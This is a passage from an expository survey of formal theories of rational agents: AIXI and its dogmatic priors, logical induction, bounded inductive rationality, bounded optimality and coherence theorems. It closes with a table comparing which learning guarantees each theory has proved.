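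ε / (1 + ε)

which is less than ε. AIXI therefore sticks to π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε.

With ε = 0.1, the agent thinks any deviation from π has a 91 per cent chance of leading to hell. If π pulls a lever that gives a reward of 0.2 per step, the agent never tries the lever next to it, which gives a reward of 1. In a guessing game, π could be a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than chance. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic. Making the agent more patient doesn't solve this problem, just as it didn't help the agent that feared to raise its arm.

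Requiring short translations to and from a familiar language would not exclude all such languages. The dogmatic language with ε = 0.1 needs only 4 extra bits to run an ordinary program. The reverse translation has to include a description of π, but many bad policies have short descriptions. Someone would also have to choose the familiar language, which is the original problem.

The intelligence measure has the same weakness. An AIXI built on one language can score close to the minimum by another, and for any chosen margin, there is a language in which doing nothing scores within that margin of the maximum. If the agent's lifetime is fixed at m steps, there is a prior under which every policy is Bayes-optimal. Under that prior, the agent's actions behave as if they were combined with a secret random string before taking effect, so no choice is better than any other. *Nonparametric General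 Reinforcement Learning* adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from acting at all.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy. For a rival to improve on any policy π, the two must at some point choose different actions after the same history. But some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than π there, so it doesn't improve on π.

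Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard. AIXI does learn to predict how much reward its own policy will earn, and a Bayes-optimal agent that knows it is in a Markov decision process without traps comes to act optimally if it looks further and further ahead.

Later work mostly adds to AIXI instead of defending its original claims. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends more exploration, for instance by posterior sampling, which brings back the recklessness described earlier. Peter Sunehag and Hutter make the agent optimistic, which lets them prove guarantees for each environment in a limited class. If a few laws generate the class, the bounds can depend on the number of laws instead of the number of environments. For example, ten features with two possible laws each give 1,024 environments but only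 20 laws.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) drops the model of the environment. Its agent, AIQI, directly predicts the total reward over the next H steps, rounded to one of a fixed number of levels. Somebody still has to choose a prior, which is now over ways of predicting reward.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a general utility function over histories. Its proof that an optimal policy exists requires this function to be continuous, so that events in the distant future make little difference. This rules out, for example, a utility of 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses a button at step t, and 0 if it never does. With that function, the agent always does better by waiting one more step but gets 0 if it waits forever, so no policy is optimal. Even a general utility function over histories can't represent an agent's concern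 for people it never observes, since a history contains only the agent's own actions and observations.

Kosoy also objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that AIXI judges simplicity differently from physicists. Physicists call a theory simple if its equations for particles or fields are short, whereas AIXI favours short programs that predict its own observations. Equations for the colours on a person's retina would be far more complicated than the underlying laws of physics.

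### Logical induction

AIXI has unlimited time to compute, so it never faces uncertainty about a calculation it hasn't finished. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty. If a claim about the 87,653rd digit of π is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of the axioms. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) tries to define good reasoning about claims that haven't yet been proved.

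Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for a share in every mathematical statement, and the share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. A trader is any strategy for buying and selling these shares that a program can compute in polynomial time. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, given what the slow process has proved so far, have a lower limit over time but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

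If a reasoner always priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 40 cents, a trader could sell one share for each digit and gain about 30 cents per share on average. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, provided nobody can predict the digits efficiently. A reasoner who priced both a statement and its negation at 45 cents would lose 10 cents to anyone who bought the pair. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many such properties from the one criterion and give an algorithm that satisfies it. The algorithm gives each trader on a list a limited budget and searches for prices at which their combined trades would gain almost nothing.

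The logical induction criterion places no limit on how long the reasoner takes. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on a finite number of days, so it could price every statement at 50 cents for a billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, has poor convergence bounds and doesn't decide what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also notes the lack of known upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and of useful estimates of how much computation it needs.

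Kosoy is relatively forgiving about missing convergence rates. When a critic raised the same complaint about her own forecasting method for incomplete models, she replied that one paper can cover only so much, and that a classic article on how opinions converge had no rates either. She objects to logical induction for other reasons. She doesn't see why an agent should worry about traders if its environment gives nobody the chance to make those trades, since in her view beliefs exist to serve goals. She also finds no interesting guarantees for agents that learn from reward, and she doubts that logic offers anything tractable for reasoning about programs too long to run that a simpler method couldn't provide.

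Demski accepted that the imaginary trades were a weakness, but thought the many attractive properties that follow from the idea counted strongly in its favor. He also valued the freedom it gives a logical inductor to change its prices just by thinking, much as people sometimes sleep on a question and wake up with a firmer view without having observed anything new. A strict Bayesian has to regard such a change as a mistake or look for hidden evidence. Kosoy answered that her Turing reinforcement learning covers these cases, because the results of computations are the hidden evidence.

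Demski and Kosoy also disagreed about goals. Demski gave the example of an agent that only wants to press a button at some point, however late, and argued informally that an agent with a logical inductor's beliefs would eventually press it. Kosoy doubted that such goals make sense, and asked for a rigorous theorem. She said she would be convinced by a theory that kept all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and allowed more kinds of goals, but that logical induction wasn't one. Demski agreed, though he suspected that a broader theory contains both.

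Demski also said he couldn't name a decision problem on which an agent would do badly because it lacked logic. He claims that a theory without logic explains less about how capable agents reason. This defence is coherent, but Kosoy's checks don't measure this kind of explanation. Logical induction did help to move her from pure Bayesianism towards incomplete models, she says.

Turning these beliefs into decisions is hard. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant considers an agent that can take $5 or $10 and compares its expected utility given each choice. If the agent is nearly certain to take the $5, a bet on what would happen if it took the $10 almost never pays out. Traders then have no way to correct a mistaken price, so the agent can keep believing that taking the $10 would turn out worse. Occasional random choices would expose the mistake, but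 Garrabrant doesn't think a theory of rationality should need them.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the difficulty by never asking what an untaken option would have paid. In each round, their agent picks an option and estimates its reward. A hypothesis does much the same, recommending an option and promising a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

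1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have followed its recommendations often enough to show that it breaks its promises. The total of (reward − promise) over these tests must go to minus infinity.

Suppose one option pays the value of a remote binary digit of π, 0 or 1, and the other pays a known amount x. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should compute the digit, which may be impossible in practice. Following the hypothesis "take x and expect x" always pays the expected amount, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Following "take the digit and expect 0.49" pays more than 0.49 on average, so the estimate must also reach 0.49, and by the same argument any other figure below 0.5. Since the agent can't overestimate, it has to earn the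 larger of x and 0.5 on average. If nobody can predict the digits, the agent must take the digit when x is below 0.5 and take x when it is above 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues reject low regret as a requirement because of problems like the following. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take the certain 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A deterministic agent that takes the certain option in a share q of the rounds earns q/2 per round. Always taking the other option would have earned q per round, if we hold the predictions fixed. The agent's regret per round is therefore

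max(½, q) − q/2

The sensible agent, which always takes the certain option (q = 1), has a regret of 0.5. An agent that takes the certain option half the time lowers its regret to 0.25, the minimum, but its reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the certain option nearly every time.

This is a good argument against external regret, but not against the regret bounds Kosoy wants. Under policy regret, the predictor may respond to the alternative, so always taking the other option earns nothing and the sensible agent has no regret. The deeper difference is that Oesterheld and colleagues consider only the reward in the current round, so an agent can meet their criterion while ignoring how its choice harms its later options.

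The criterion also allows many outcomes when such agents play each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two of them can learn to cooperate, earning 3 each, whereas learners with low external regret end up defecting. But the theorem permits almost any result in which both do better than the 1 they can guarantee themselves, such as cooperating together in 5 per cent of rounds and defecting together in the rest, for an average of 1.1 each.

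An auction produces an agent of this kind. The hypotheses bid for control of each round, and the winner pays its bid and collects the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its savings, which begin at zero and grow by a small allowance. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same amount would not be enough.

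How fast the agent learns depends on the allowance. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n · i²) in round n. Suppose hypothesis 1 reliably earns 0.5 and hypothesis 10 would earn 0.9. Hypothesis 10 must accumulate more than 0.5 before it can win a round, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. With an allowance of 1/(√n · i²), it takes about 660 rounds, though the agent may overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime. Both versions satisfy the criterion because it restricts the agent only in the limit.

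### Bounded optimality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian call a program boundedly optimal if no other program that the same machine can run has a higher expected utility in the given environments. The economist Herbert Simon had earlier studied agents that stop deliberating once they find something good enough, and the statistician I. J. Good had distinguished perfect rationality from a second type that takes account of the time and effort that thinking requires.

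Bounded optimality conflicts with the usual approach of starting from an ideal program and approximating it. If a chess program needs ten minutes to find the best move but has only three, a boundedly optimal program may instead use a rule of thumb that finds a decent move in a second. Russell and Subramanian suspect, but have not proved, that programs designed to make the right choice given unlimited time are poor starting points for designing bounded ones. If they are right, a proof that an algorithm eventually approaches Bayes-optimality is weak evidence that anyone should use it.

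If one averages performance over environments, using the agent's prior to weight them, a boundedly optimal program comes as close to Bayes-optimality as its machine allows. The definition doesn't limit how far short the program can fall. On a machine with no memory, for example, the best program for the two noiseless levers may always pull left and learn nothing.

Finding the best program is usually hard, so Russell and Subramanian also study a weaker property, in which a program need only match the best one when it runs on a machine faster by some constant factor. This is easier to achieve when, for example, the deadline is unknown. Suppose a designer knows the best method for any given amount of time, and the deadline turns out to be 100 seconds. A machine four times as fast can do 400 seconds of the old machine's work by then. The program can run the methods for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to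 128 seconds, which take 255 seconds of the old machine's time in total. It therefore finishes a method meant for more than 100 seconds without knowing the deadline in advance.

Oesterheld and colleagues observe that bounded optimality moves the hard decision problem from the agent to its designer, who may also face the paradoxes of prediction. The agents they propose are easier to construct in general, but behave sensibly only in the limit.

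### Coherence theorems

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem both give a reason to maximize expected utility, whereas AIXI assumes that an agent should do so. Both theorems determine an agent's utility function from its preferences, up to a choice of zero point and scale, and Savage's also determines the agent's probabilities.

Neither theorem determines what the agent should initially believe, what it should want, how quickly it should learn, or how it should find the best option. An agent that is certain the left lever pays can satisfy every condition and never try the right lever. AIXI with a dogmatic prior has the same problem, even though it is coherent and gives every computable environment a positive probability.

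Coherence is still a useful minimum requirement, and weaker versions of it can be productive. In the betting argument for ordinary probability, an agent must not hold beliefs that let somebody construct a set of bets on which the agent is sure to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weaker form of this argument, in which the opponent must find the bets efficiently. Savage's theory can also represent Alice's reasons for donating without replacing her real goal with a substitute.

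### The results side by side

In the table below, "proved" means that a theorem provides the guarantee within the limits given in the cell. "Proved impossible" means that a counterexample rules out the guarantee for the theory as its authors define it. Where a cell says "no result found", a theorem may still exist. The bottom row covers ordinary learning theory in small Markov decision processes (MDPs) for comparison.

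| Theory | Bound for each environment | Learning rate | Feasible approximation of Bayes-optimality | Irreversible mistakes | Wrong hypothesis class | Unobserved goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Proved impossible | Proved impossible | No result found | Proved impossible | Proved impossible | No result found |
| Logical induction | Proved for beliefs, in the limit | Proved impossible from the criterion alone | No result found | No result found | Proved for beliefs, in the limit | No result found |
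| Bounded inductive rationality | Proved for immediate reward, in the limit | Proved impossible from the criterion alone | No result found | Proved impossible | Proved for immediate reward, in the limit | No result found |
| Bounded optimality | No result found | No result found | No result found | Proved impossible | No result found | No result found |
| Coherence theorems | Proved impossible | Proved impossible | Proved impossible in general, if NP-hard problems have no fast solution | Proved impossible | Proved impossible | Proved impossible |
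| Infra-Bayesian theory | Proved for learnable classes | Proved for some classes | No result found | Proved impossible | Proved if some incomplete model is true | No result found |
| Learning theory for small MDPs | Proved without traps | Proved without traps | Proved without traps | Proved with an adviser | Proved if the hypotheses are nearly right | Proved if an experiment can measure them |

Some of AIXI's failures don't come from traps. With a dogmatic prior, it can ignore a better lever even when every lever is harmless, and Leike and Hutter's theorem also applies in environments that no program can compute. Most of the failures in the coherence row come from the agent that is certain of a falsehood, which would also never test which treatment works for the unseen patient.

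The theories hardly differ in the column for irreversible mistakes, because no agent can solve the two-button problem without help. Kosoy's delegation theorem covers agents that have an adviser, and no similar theorem has been found for the other candidates.

Counting the cells marked "proved" is a bad way to rank theories of agents in the real world, because it would put the bottom row first. Each entry in that row comes from a different theorem, often about a different agent, and most require a small number of states. The table lacks a column for how much of the world each theory's hypotheses can describe. If that column were added and given enough weight, AIXI would rise, since its hypotheses include every computable environment, and the bottom row would fall.

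Among the other candidates, infra-Bayesian theory has the most proofs, which isn't surprising because the columns come from Kosoy's programme and she developed the theory to meet those requirements. Its lead also depends on including the learning rate. If a reader doesn't mind how long learning takes and drops that column, logical induction and bounded inductive rationality have as many proofs. The choice would then depend on what the agent has to do. Infra-Bayesian theory covers actions with lasting effects, while the other two cover agents that are unsure of the results of their own calculations.

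A reader who believes the agent's hypotheses will include the truth can ignore the column for a wrong hypothesis class. For that reader, infra-Bayesian theory loses its main advantage over ordinary learning theory, which has the more demanding notion of regret.

The critic who preferred a good fixed prior would drop both the bound for each environment and the learning rate, and judge a theory by expected utility alone. AIXI and the coherence theorems then do best, since most of their failures no longer count. AIXI also specifies a definite kind of prior, but the dogmatic priors show that simplicity alone doesn't make a prior good. If the critic also requires feasible computation, none of the general theories has been proved to meet both requirements. Bounded optimality at least sets the right standard, because it compares a program only with others that the same machine could run.
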